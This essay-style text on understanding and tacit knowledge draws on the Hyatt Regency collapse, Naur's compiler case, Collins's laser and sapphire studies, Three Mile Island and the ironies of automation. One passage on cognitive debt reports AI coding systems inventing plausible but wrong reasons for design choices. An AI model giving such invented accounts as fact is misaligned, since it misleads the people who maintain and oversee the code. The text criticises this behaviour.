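Stephen Grimm defends a traditional view that understanding why something happened is knowing its causes. This seems to require too little, since a hotel manager could know, on the Bureau's excellent authority, that the change of rods helped to cause the collapse, and be unable to say anything more. Grimm answers that the objection treats knowing a cause as accepting a true sentence. On his version, a person has to grasp how one thing depends on another, here by seeing that the upper nut must hold both walkways because of where the lower rod is attached. The manager has not grasped this. The answer deals with the manager, but it depends mostly on the idea of grasping, and a critic can ask what grasping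 is if it isn't an ability.

Alison Hills holds that understanding involves abilities. Someone who understands why the walkways fell can follow an explanation, put it in their own words and draw the right conclusion about a similar case with different facts. She argues that people can't acquire these abilities simply by being told something, although they can easily acquire knowledge that way.

But a trained listener often seems to need only to be told. A structural engineer who hears that the lower walkway hung from the upper beam will see the doubled load at once. Some defenders of the traditional view add that the abilities Hills describes are just the ones anyone uses to come to know a correct explanation, so understanding requires nothing beyond that knowledge. Hills's side can reply that the engineer already had the abilities and needed only the missing fact, while the hotel manager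 gained much less from the same message.

Suppose an engineer working on a similar hotel knows only the instruction "do not split the rod". The instruction would prevent a repeat of the Kansas City change. But if a builder proposed hanging the lower walkway from its own rods, which would run past the upper beam to the roof, the engineer would probably reject the change because it uses two rods in place of one. The change would be harmless, since each nut would still hold only *P*. If another builder kept the rod whole but removed the nut under the upper beam and stood the upper walkway on posts resting on the lower beam, the engineer would approve because no rod had been split. The nut under the lower beam would then carry 2*P*.

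This engineer doesn't understand on either Grimm's account or Hills's. Another engineer who heard the same instruction, worked out the reason for it and judged both proposals correctly would understand on both accounts. The remaining dispute is whether that understanding is a kind of knowledge. Smith (2014), in *Explanation, understanding, and control*, offers a more practical criterion for people who have to approve changes. A person who understands why something is so has a successful explanation of it and can use it to form rational intentions under a range of conditions. Deciding which of the two builders to refuse would be an example.

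Duncan's case is hard to fit into an account of understanding based on abilities. He was a licensed structural engineer and could presumably have worked out the doubled load in a few minutes. Yet, according to Structure magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*, he "seemingly failed to detect the load amplification." He had the general ability but apparently did not apply it to this connection, so a test of his knowledge of statics would have revealed little about whether he understood the walkways.

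The steelworkers may have acted more safely on hearsay than the engineer did with his training. On 30 October 1979 the architect's log noted a report that they were refusing to work on the fourth-floor walkway because of a comment by the team then inspecting the lobby's connections. The entry does not include the comment, which may have had nothing to do with the rods.

### Understanding by luck

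Jonathan Kvanvig argues that a person can understand something by luck, even when that luck would rule out knowledge. Suppose nearly all of a library's books about the collapse are wrong, and a student happens to pick an accurate one. The student could easily have picked a wrong one, so many philosophers would deny that the student knows why the walkways fell. But the student can answer any what-if question about the walkways, and Kvanvig considers this enough for understanding.

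Pritchard, another philosopher, accepts that conclusion for the student but not for every lucky reader. Suppose the book were a novel whose author invented a collapse that happened to match the real one. Pritchard would say its reader does not understand why the Kansas City walkways fell, because the reader's beliefs match the event only by coincidence.

One reply to Kvanvig is that the student does know. The author of the accurate book had knowledge and passed it on, and the bad books did no harm because the student never opened them. If so, the example doesn't separate understanding from knowledge. One objection to Pritchard is that the novel's reader could redesign the connection as well as the student could, so it seems strange that only one of them understands. Pritchard's best defence may be that the novel's reader understands how such a structure *would* fail, but not why this one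 did.

An owner who has to rely on an engineer's judgement has a more practical reason to care whether the engineer is right only by luck. An engineer who believes whatever book happens to be available may be right about one hotel but will probably be wrong about the next.

### Deeper explanations

A correct explanation of a design can fail once the design changes slightly. Hitchcock and Woodward measure an explanation's depth by the range of changes under which it still holds. Their formula for how water affects a plant's growth might work for slightly more or less water but fail if someone flooded the pot. An account of how roots take up water and air would still apply, so it would be deeper.

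The shallowest explanation of the collapse is that too many people were standing on the walkways. With fewer people the walkways might have lasted the evening, but this explanation is almost useless to a designer, since the connections could barely support the empty walkways. A second explanation is that the walkways fell because Havens split the rods. This distinguishes the original design from the one that was built, but it wrongly implies that a builder who runs separate rods from each walkway to the roof would have the same problem. A deeper explanation is that each connection has to hold everything that hangs from its beam, and fails when this load exceeds its strength. Let *P* be the load that one walkway puts on a connection. If a builder hangs *n* equal walkways in a chain, each from the one above, the top connection carries *nP*. With continuous rods, every connection carries *P*,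 however many walkways there are. An engineer can therefore predict that adding a third walkway to the chain would raise the load on the top connection to 3*P*.

Depth in this sense differs from detail. The Bureau used a computer model to estimate the force on every rod in the Hyatt. Those estimates are far more detailed than *nP* but apply only to that building. Some details do add depth. The Bureau found that a connection's strength rose linearly with the area of its weld, so an engineer could predict the effect of a larger weld, at least within the range the Bureau tested.

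Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that early versions of Woodward's theory can't show why a broad explanation is ever better than a fine-grained physical one. If answering more what-if questions makes an explanation better, an account of every atom in the beam should be better than the engineer's account of loads and strengths, even though no builder could use it. One way to avoid this result is to count only the changes people might make, such as rearranging the rods, adding a walkway or thickening a weld. An explanation's depth then depends partly on its purpose, which may disappoint philosophers who want a measure that doesn't.

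It is a reasonable standard for builders, and by that standard the split rods alone are a poor explanation of the collapse. Someone who accepted that explanation could have rehung the walkways on continuous rods with the same connections, which had only 60% of the strength expected under the code.

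## A compiler and a laser whose documents were not enough

The Hyatt Regency's builders lacked information that a note on the drawings would have given them, but other people have had ample documents and still misjudged a change. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) describes two groups of programmers who worked on the same compiler.

### Group A and group B

Group A had written a compiler for one programming language. Group B had to write a compiler for a slightly extended version of that language, to run on a different computer, and decided to start from group A's work. Under a contract, group A supplied the annotated program text, full documentation, much written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

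Group B worked out how to add the extensions and sent its proposals to group A for review. In several major cases, the proposals made no use of facilities that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed at length. Group B instead wanted to add patches that would have destroyed the compiler's "power and simplicity". Members of group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

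Naur gives no technical details, but an invented example shows how a change can work and still do damage. Suppose the compiler has a table with a row for each arithmetic operator, such as plus and times. Three parts of the compiler use the table: one works out the order of calculation, one reports errors and one produces the machine's instructions. The extended language adds an operator for powers. A programmer who understands the table adds a row, and all three parts can then handle powers. A programmer who doesn't might add a special test for powers to each part. Both compilers give correct results. But if someone later writes a fourth part that uses the table, perhaps to make programs run faster, it won't handle powers in the patched version, and after enough patches like this nobody can rely on the table.

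Other programmers eventually took over group B's compiler without guidance from group A. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that a mass of additions had made it useless.

The story is second-hand or from memory, and no third group worked with better documents or without advice, so we can't tell from it how much the advice helped. Group B may have read carelessly, though Naur calls its members highly motivated. Still, they had the relevant facts in writing and did not see where those facts applied, much as Hills would expect of people who have only been told something.

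Naur's other case is an industrial production monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. The producer's fault-finding programmers had worked on it full time for several years, starting while it was still being designed. They relied on what they knew and on the annotated program text, and could not think of any other document that would help them. Programmers who ran the system at particular sites had documentation and full guidance but regularly got stuck. The fault-finding programmers traced these problems to a poor understanding of the documents and solved them easily.

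### What a programmer's theory contains

Naur concluded that the main product of programming is the programmers' own knowledge, which he called their theory of the program. He took the word from Ryle, for whom a person with a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Naur's programmer can do three things that go beyond the documents:

- Relate the program to the world. In the library program, the programmer can say that line 5 represents the days of grace, and that lost books appear nowhere because the program was never meant to deal with them.
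- Say why each part is as it is, for example why the limit is three days.
- Respond well to a request for a change. If the library wants to charge more for films than for books, the programmer can see which existing part of the program the request resembles.

These correspond to knowing what a system does, why its makers designed it that way, and how to change it safely. A programmer could hardly do any of them without also knowing how the program works.

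Naur gave two arguments that nobody can write such a theory down completely. First, a programmer may justify a choice by citing a design rule, but still has to judge that the rule applies, as Ryle's chess player must with his maxims. Second, a good change depends on noticing that a new demand is similar to something the program already does. Naur thought people cannot reduce such similarities to criteria, just as they cannot for similarities between faces, tunes or tastes of wine.

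On this view, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if computers still run it. Naur called it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from the documentation alone. In his practical advice he was milder, warning that an attempt would be costly and might produce a different theory that conflicts with the program text. He thought a new team would usually do better to discard the text and solve the problem again. He advised that newcomers to a living program work alongside people who already have its theory, as music students work with a teacher.

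The arguments show that documents can't replace judgement, but programmers with good judgement might still recover most of a theory from good documents. In *Holding A Theory*, codepoetics replies that the program itself conveys part of its theory. In the invented compiler, for example, a reader who finds 20 operators in one table has a strong hint about where to put the next one. codepoetics adds that language models lack a theory of the program and tend to extend it in odd ways, but are extremely good at following such hints.

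### Seven laboratories and one laser

The sociologist Harry Collins found a similar problem among physicists. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) describes laboratories that were trying to copy a new gas laser, the TEA laser. The laser needs an even electrical discharge, but its gas is at atmospheric pressure, where electricity tends to arc. The designers used pulses too short for an arc to form, and kept the voltage manageable by sending them across the laser instead of along it. A Canadian defence laboratory had a TEA laser running early in 1968 but kept it secret until announcing it in 1970.

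In the summer of 1971, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser. He interviewed their members and later visited five laboratories in North America. A working laser was easy to recognise because, as he told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), the beam could make a laboratory wall smoke.

Nobody interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. One visit was often not enough. Two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser failed. Another group made what looked to them like an exact copy, could not get it to work and gave up.

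Secrecy was partly to blame. Laboratories competed for grants and prestige, and they published the early articles mainly to establish who had been first. A member of the Canadian laboratory said an article always contains enough to prove that its authors have done something, but never enough for others to do it. Another scientist admitted telling visitors the truth, "but not the whole truth".

But the builders could not have passed on everything even if they had wanted to, because they did not know what mattered. One had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked. The length of one wire turned out to be crucial. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not how far apart to put them. People who worked from one naturally put the heavy capacitor, which stores the charge for each pulse, on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode was then so long that its inductance,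 which slows any change in the current, stopped the laser from working. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

Builders were too careful with the electrodes. One laboratory had passed on equations for their curved shape, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations could not overcome the difficulties. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that better cooperation could have saved about six months and £2,000.

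Collins thought this case probably favoured his argument more than most would, because the technique was too new for physicists to have learned the necessary skills in their training. He also accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help. One British and one French laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced design.

It is harder to tell how many failures better articles would have prevented. In 2021 Collins remembered the published information as very good, but in 1974 he had reported that some builders thought the early articles more misleading than helpful. By then a journal had also published unusually thorough instructions, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory decided to follow them. It first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct, and changed the electrode material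 after the call.

### Ringing a sapphire

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a measurement that Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat. A crystal's quality factor, *Q*, indicates how slowly it stops ringing after something sets it vibrating. If it rings at a frequency *f*, the vibration shrinks to about 37% of its original size in a time

*τ* = *Q*/(π*f*).

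A team at Moscow State University had reported values of *Q* up to 400 million for sapphire. For a small crystal that vibrates 40,000 times a second, this gives a *τ* of 53 minutes. The best result elsewhere was about 50 million, or less than 7 minutes. The difference mattered to physicists planning gravitational-wave detectors, because mirrors with a high *Q* add less noise to the signal.

To measure *Q*, experimenters hang a sapphire cylinder from a loop of thread in a vacuum, set it ringing with an electric field and use a laser to watch the vibration fade. Friction in the thread or its clamp drains energy, so a poorly set-up experiment gives too low a value. It is much harder to get too high a value by accident. The Western failures therefore did little to refute the Russian claim, but some physicists still doubted it.

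In 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a member of the Russian team, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then visited Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high value. But the Glasgow team had seen how carefully the Russians worked and were convinced that their results were genuine. They stayed convinced even when three weeks of work on a piece of Russian sapphire produced no more than 20 million, and Checkhov then wrote, after checking his notebooks, that the piece was not as good as he had said. In June 1999, after he had spent another week with them, they measured more than 100 million. One of them later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

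Some of what Checkhov taught them could have been written in a paper. He used a very short thread, so that its vibrations were less likely to match the crystal's and drain the crystal's energy. He also saved hours by using a poorer vacuum in trial runs. A book by the Russian team even had a diagram with a short thread, but a reader could easily assume the diagram was only schematic.

Greasing the thread was harder to describe. The book recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touched the crystal. The crystal wobbled if there was too much grease, and the thread stuck and slipped if there was too little. The physicists learned to judge the amount from the look of the band of grease on the crystal. Checkhov sometimes greased a thread by running it across the bridge of his nose, and the Glasgow team found that this worked only with some people's skin.

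The team's leader thought the main lesson was patience. In the past the team might have accepted a value after a morning of consistent runs, whereas Checkhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days. Collins suggested that scientists should report how many attempts a result took at first and how many it still takes, so that others know how long to persist. But an Australian group mentioned its own replication in July 1999, so personal contact was not the only way to succeed.

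### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The idea that scientists have tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. He started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell." Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, discusses two of his examples. People can recognise a face among a million but usually can't say how. Cyclists keep their balance by steering into a curve whose radius *r* depends on their speed *v* and their angle of imbalance *α*:

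*r* ∝ *v*²/*α*.

At twice the speed, a rider must steer a curve four times as wide to correct the same imbalance. Riders do this without knowing the formula, and nobody could calculate fast enough to use it while riding.

Thornton points out that Polanyi's remark could mean either that people can't put all their knowledge into words at once, or that they can never put some of it into words. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins complains that Polanyi tended to mystify the subject, and divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why it is tacit.

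| Kind | Why it is tacit | Engineering example | Could people make it explicit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | People keep it secret, or don't realise that someone else needs it | Knowing that the laser's capacitor must sit close to the electrode | Yes, at least a bit at a time |
| Somatic | It is part of what a person's body and brain can do | Greasing a thread by eye and touch | Yes, in principle |
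| Collective | It belongs to a community's way of life | Deciding how rough a part can be and still count as good work | No, as far as anyone can foresee |

Collins uses a master baker as an example of collective knowledge. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but it can't judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, add that scientists use somatic knowledge to build and handle equipment, and collective knowledge to judge whether other scientists are skilled and trustworthy. The Glasgow team needed collective knowledge to decide that Checkhov was worth believing. Most activities involve all three kinds of knowledge, and a learner can't easily tell them apart because learning any of them seems to require time with someone who already has it.

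Making somatic knowledge explicit may not help a learner. An engineer might use Polanyi's formula for balancing a bicycle to build a robot that rides one, but a child would still have to practise.

Much of Naur's "theory" looks relational, though he did not divide it in this way. Group A could have told group B which facilities to use for each extension, and did so as soon as it saw the proposals. Programmers can also explain most of the reasons behind a program and how each part relates to the world. Group A's speed in spotting a bad patch came from long practice and may be partly somatic. The rest is judging which facts about the world matter to the program, and which changes count as simple or fit its structure. These judgements depend on standards that programmers share, so they are probably collective. Naur's "strictly impossible" would be right only for these judgements, and an experienced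 new team would already have many of those standards.

Critics have objected to each part of Collins's scheme. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, argues that relational knowledge shows that the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge is unclear. The scientist who answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing could have explained the missing knowledge in a minute, so it seems odd to put it in the same category as knowing how to ride a bicycle.

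Thornton objects that Collins often describes a process rather than anyone's knowledge of it. Some physicists copied a working laser and so gave theirs a short lead without realising that the length mattered. It is not clear that anybody knew anything about the lead. Collins can answer that people who build working lasers know how to build them, whether or not they know how they do it. This is reasonable as long as they keep copying. But a builder who doesn't know the lead must be short may lengthen it while tidying the bench, and so lacks the knowledge needed to change the laser without breaking it.

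The idea of collective knowledge is the most controversial. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, explains Collins's view that this knowledge is located in society, whose members' brains are connected much as neurones are within one brain. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* counters that such arguments mistake a claim about what understanding logically requires for a fact about groups, and that a social account doesn't need anything collective. For instance, programmers might learn from one another what counts as a clean change, yet each end up with slightly different habits. On either view, a company about to lose its experienced programmers should let newcomers work with them before they leave.

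### Debts of understanding

When an AI system writes the code, there may be no group A to ask. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, applies Naur's idea to this case. Programmers have long used "technical debt" for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Storey adds cognitive debt, the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of its system, and intent debt, the lack of any record of the system's goals, constraints and design rationale. Oertel and colleagues used "cognitive debt" for what individual programmers fail to understand, but Storey applies it to the team. No single person has to understand the whole system, as long as the team collectively understands enough to change it safely.

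Storey had watched students in an entrepreneurship course build software products quickly. In the eighth week, one team found that simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. They had not written the reasons down either.

The debts can make one another worse. A newcomer can't form an accurate picture of a system whose purpose nobody recorded, and people who don't understand a system are more likely to make poor changes to it. Storey argues that teams should record their intentions when they make a decision, because recovering them later is difficult and sometimes impossible. Some practitioners think instead that teams can reconstruct whatever they turn out to need, and others doubt that teams need this kind of understanding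 at all, since managers have always had to trust the people who do the work.

One of Storey's remedies resembles Naur's advice to discard a dead program and start again. Because code now takes little effort to produce, a team can have an AI agent rebuild a feature with different tests or a different design. But Naur expected the new team to gain a theory by solving the problem itself. If an agent does the rebuilding, the team will learn much less unless its members work through the choices.

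One student team's story can't show how common the problem is. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 76 blog posts, company articles and similar sources by software practitioners, who describe code that passes its tests although nobody on the team can explain it. The gap stays hidden until someone has to change the code or deal with a failure, and one practitioner says that a ten-minute fix can then become a four-hour investigation. They blame shallower reviews, pressure to deliver and the speed at which AI produces code. Their remedies include smaller changes, written reasons, pair programming, and a rule that nobody may add code to a product if they can't explain it.

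These accounts show what worries practitioners, but not how often it happens. People who write about AI online may be unusually enthusiastic or sceptical, and Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately give no frequencies. The review is also not fully independent of Storey, who co-wrote it and whose February 2026 blog post prompted many of the accounts. The harm is not inevitable either. In one of the experiments on AI-assisted programmers, students who understood their programs less well extended them about as well as the other students did.

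Some of the practitioners use AI to repair the loss, by asking it to explain unfamiliar code or quiz them about it. Storey warns that a team that has AI write its documentation may get only the appearance of understanding. Tavantzis and colleagues likewise doubt that reading an explanation gives people the same insight as doing the work. But a reader can at least check an explanation of how code works, by tracing the code or running it. Someone who does this may build a sound program model, probably faster than without the explanation.

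Explanations of why the code is as it is are less reliable, because the reason may not be in the code. Suppose the library allows three days' grace because a van collects returned books from its branches every third day. An AI system that has only the program might answer that the grace period allows for weekends, which is plausible but wrong. One practitioner in the review complains of such invented reasons and thinks them worse than an admission of ignorance. If the van later starts coming every day, a librarian who believes the invented reason won't see that the grace period can be shortened.

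AI can still help preserve a reason while somebody knows it. Another practitioner points out that the information an AI system had in a coding session disappears when the session ends, unless someone saves it. Others extract decisions from their conversations with agents and keep them with the code. If the librarian had mentioned the van when asking for the program, the agent could have recorded it in a comment beside line 5.

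## Three Mile Island and reasoning from how the plant works

On the morning of 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania began to behave in a way its operators had never seen, even in training. They had little time to ask anyone for help. They misread the reactor's condition for more than two hours, and part of the core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the accident as the most serious at an American commercial nuclear plant, although the small release of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

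### A valve that did not close

The core heats water that circulates under high pressure, which keeps it liquid far above its usual boiling point. This coolant passes its heat to a second circuit, whose water boils into steam that drives the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer is attached to the first circuit. It holds water beneath a cushion of steam, which keeps the pressure steady.

At about 4 a.m. the pumps feeding the second circuit stopped. The coolant could no longer get rid of its heat, so its pressure rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to let steam out. The reactor shut itself down after eight seconds, though its fuel still gave off heat at about 6% of the earlier rate. The relief valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck open.

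The control room had a light for this valve. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) found that the light showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators believed the valve had closed.

Two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure started the emergency pumps, which added about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising, and the operators soon cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The President's Commission concluded that if they had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

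Shortly after 5 a.m. the pumps that circulate the coolant began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators had shut down all four by 5:41 to protect them, and the core lost its forced cooling. At 6:22 somebody closed the block valve, a backup on the same line, and the leak stopped. By then the water was below the top of the core, and the operators didn't turn the emergency pumps back up for almost another hour.

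### Skills, rules and knowledge

The water plant illustrated Rasmussen's levels of description. He also distinguished three ways people control a system, using the Three Mile Island operators' testimony as an example. In skill-based control, people make practised movements smoothly, without conscious attention. In rule-based control, they recognise a familiar situation and apply a stored rule. When no rule fits, they need knowledge-based control, which means reasoning from a mental model of the system. The water plant's ecological display was meant to support this kind of reasoning.

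Rasmussen uses a flow meter to show how one instrument can serve all three. An operator who turns a valve to keep the needle on a mark is using skill. An operator who sees the needle above zero with the valve closed may follow a rule and recalibrate the meter. If it still reads above zero, the operator has to think about what could make water flow past a closed valve, and may suspect a leak.

| Mode | Actions at Three Mile Island |
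|---|---|
| Skill-based | Probably the hand movements that brought the flow down to a chosen value |
| Rule-based | Cutting the emergency water because the level was high; stopping the coolant pumps because they shook |
| Knowledge-based | Stopping the pumps that were emptying a flooded basement sump, because the water might be radioactive and nobody knew where it came from |

Some actions are harder to classify. An emergency procedure gave 200 °F in the drain pipe below the relief valve as the sign of an open valve. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, recalled readings of about 230 °F, but he reasoned that the valve had opened briefly and that the pipe would take time to cool. He was reasoning from how the plant works, but he assumed that the valve had closed. The pipe had also run hot for months because of a small leak, so the crew was used to ignoring the high temperature.

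It is also unclear what led someone to close the block valve. An engineer from the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, asked during a conference call whether anyone had shut it, which may have prompted somebody to do so. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, credited a supervisor from the next shift, but also testified that the crew closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to do. If so, the crew stopped the leak without following a rule or diagnosing the problem.

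### Finding the leak from two gauges

The control room displayed the coolant's pressure and temperature, and an operator could have inferred the leak from them. The higher the pressure, the hotter water must be before it boils. It boils at 212 °F (100 °C) at normal air pressure, but at about 647 °F at the reactor's normal pressure of 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi). The first three columns below come from *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), which the NRC sent to plants eight days after the accident. The boiling points come from standard steam tables.

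| Time since the first pumps stopped | Pressure | Coolant temperature | Boiling point at that pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 2,147 psi | 611 °F | about 646 °F |
| 6 minutes | 1,350 psi | 584 °F | about 584 °F |
| 20 to 60 minutes | about 1,015 psi | about 550 °F | about 550 °F |

The reasoning takes four steps:

1. After six minutes the coolant has reached its boiling point, so steam is forming outside the pressurizer, including in the core.
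2. Steam at these pressures takes up 15 to 20 times as much room as the water it came from. It pushes water into the pressurizer, so a high level there no longer means that the reactor has plenty of water.
3. Adding water to a closed circuit should squeeze the steam cushion and raise the pressure. The pressure has fallen instead. Cooling could explain that, but the temperature is steady, so coolant must be escaping.
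4. The hot drain pipe points to the relief valve. Closing the block valve should stop the leak.

The second step is the least obvious, so an example with invented figures may help. Suppose 15 tonnes of water have leaked out and one tonne has boiled. If steam takes up 20 times as much room as water, boiling that tonne pushes 19 tonnes of water into the pressurizer. The pressurizer then holds 4 tonnes more, although the reactor has lost 15.

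But the operators had been trained never to let the system "go solid", or fill completely with water, because without a steam cushion the pressure is hard to control. So to them, a high level meant they should add less water. Frederick later testified that the rapid rise had convinced him the emergency flow was excessive.

The rule is sound as long as the pressurizer is the only place with steam in it, because its level then follows the total amount of water. For the same reason, the reactor vessel had no water-level gauge. The NRC explains that the vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators knew the rule and the reason for it, but not that it depended on there being no steam elsewhere.

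Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in 1977, when a relief valve stuck open and they cut the emergency water while the level rose. No harm followed, because the reactor was running at only 9% power and somebody closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer saw the danger and urged the company, 13 months before Three Mile Island, to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none. The President's Commission found the same lack of understanding at the regulator, the utility and its suppliers.

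### What automation leaves to people

Four years later, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a plant can make its operators' work harder. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to replace them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers do not know how to automate. These include taking over when something goes wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation. Operators used to acquire and keep that skill through routine operation, which is now automated.

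Bainbridge described several losses that come with automation. People remember knowledge well only if they use it often, and they understand it properly only if they act on it and see the result. They also lose touch with the present state of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have time for that. Watching the automation doesn't solve this, because even motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. And if a computer has the job because it decides better and faster than people, its supervisor can't check each decision as it is made.

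Written procedures do not solve the problem, since they cannot cover every case. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions "and then put them in the system to provide intelligence." This fits Three Mile Island well, where another of the operators, Craig Faust, testified that they were still trying to work out which procedure applied when none had been written for their situation. The rest of Bainbridge's argument fits less well, because the operators' main trouble was that nobody had taught them to recognise this kind of accident, and the automatic emergency pumps were working correctly until people intervened.

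Later evidence supports parts of the argument. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* concludes from case studies in three fields that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, cites a count of 26 airline accidents between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. The count leaves out accidents that automation prevented, so it cannot show that automation made flying more dangerous.

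In a simulator test, sixteen Boeing 747 pilots flew with some of the automation switched off. They mostly still handled the controls and scanned the instruments well, including those who seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next step and noticing failed instruments. The test had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, but it suggests that practised movements last longer than the thinking needed in an emergency.

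### More automation in a nuclear control room

Researchers dispute how far the ironies of automation apply to experts in real control rooms. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their earlier analysis of 18 studies, which found that more automation went with better routine performance and less work, but worse performance when the automation failed. They named this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Few of the studies involved professionals doing realistic work.

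Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear crews in a full simulator as they carried out procedures with different amounts of computer help. More automation did not make the crews worse at dealing with faults, and by the researchers' measure it made them more aware of the situation.

The fault was a valve that failed to close, much as at Three Mile Island. But Wickens and colleagues point out that the computer system helping the crews never failed, so the experiment did not test the lumberjack effect. They add that the awareness measure covered which readings mattered, not what those readings were, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. Even with these objections, the experiment suggests that automation that keeps working can help a crew handle a broken valve.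 How the crews would have coped with bad advice from the computer is still unknown.

### Whether operators need to reason at all

Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift or, if that isn't possible, practise on simulators. A crude simulator can teach how a process behaves, but learning to react quickly takes a realistic one. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, training should teach general strategies, for example by giving trainees rare events that only the trainer knows about in advance. She also proposed that the plant shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. If a failure develops within seconds, automation has to respond reliably, and if it can't and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

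One can even argue that Three Mile Island called for better instruments and rules, not operators who reason like physicists. The President's Commission thought that a few fairly cheap control-room improvements could have helped a great deal. A gauge that subtracted the coolant's temperature from its boiling point would have read zero after six minutes.

*Bulletin 79-05A* turned the same reasoning into a rule. Once low pressure has started the emergency pumps, operators may normally stop them only after 20 minutes, and only if the coolant is at least 50 °F below its boiling point. (A second condition covers plants whose low-pressure pumps have taken over.) Operators must also look at more than the pressurizer level. Engineers call such rules symptom-based because operators can follow them from the gauge readings without first identifying the accident. A crew following this rule would have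 kept the water flowing even without knowing there was a leak.

This is a strong argument, but the rule came from people who had worked out what happens when the coolant boils. The Babcock & Wilcox engineer had done so at a desk more than a year before the accident. Operators therefore don't need to reason from how the plant works during an emergency if someone has already done it and told them the result, but this doesn't help with accidents nobody has anticipated.

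Relying more on automation has a similar limit. The bulletin also told plants to make sure that operators do not override automatic safety systems, and following that instruction would have saved the core at Three Mile Island. But in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, an automatic system wrongly pushed the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots had too little training in how to switch it off, according to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*. An instruction to trust the automation would have done harm there. To tell such cases apart, a person needs some independent way of knowing what the system is doing.

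American plants combined these approaches. The NRC lists new training and staffing requirements, better instruments and controls, stronger automatic shutdown, more resident inspectors, and programmes for sharing experience between plants, which might have carried the warning from Davis-Besse. It credits the changes with making reactors significantly safer. Because the changes were made together, we can't tell from that improvement how much was due to operators' understanding. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's point to training, procedures and design, which can also worsen the problem they are meant to solve. For example, the operators' rule against going solid came from their training.

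### Endsley's ironies of artificial intelligence

Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, argues that many of Bainbridge's ironies apply equally to AI, and adds five more. The first is that AI is still not very intelligent. It rested on the chatbots of early 2023 and has aged badly. The other four matter more as AI improves:

- A system that learns has no readable rules, and it may change after people have formed a mental model of it.
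- The more capable the system, the less people notice when they need to pay closer attention.
- Its limits and biases are hard to see, and people tend to start from its recommendation and look for support.
- Fluent language hides the cues, such as sources and conflicting data, by which people judge how far to trust a statement.

For the second of these, Endsley cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot made them more aware of their surroundings and 45% reported becoming more complacent. Both groups may be right, since a driver can look around more freely at one moment and stop paying attention at the next.

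Her remedies include AI systems that display what they have perceived and how confident they are, repeated training as a system changes, and tests of people and AI working together before anyone relies on them. She doubts that detailed explanations will help in an emergency, because people will have no time to read them. Bainbridge had made the more demanding proposal that, when people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should decide by methods and at a pace that they can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient.

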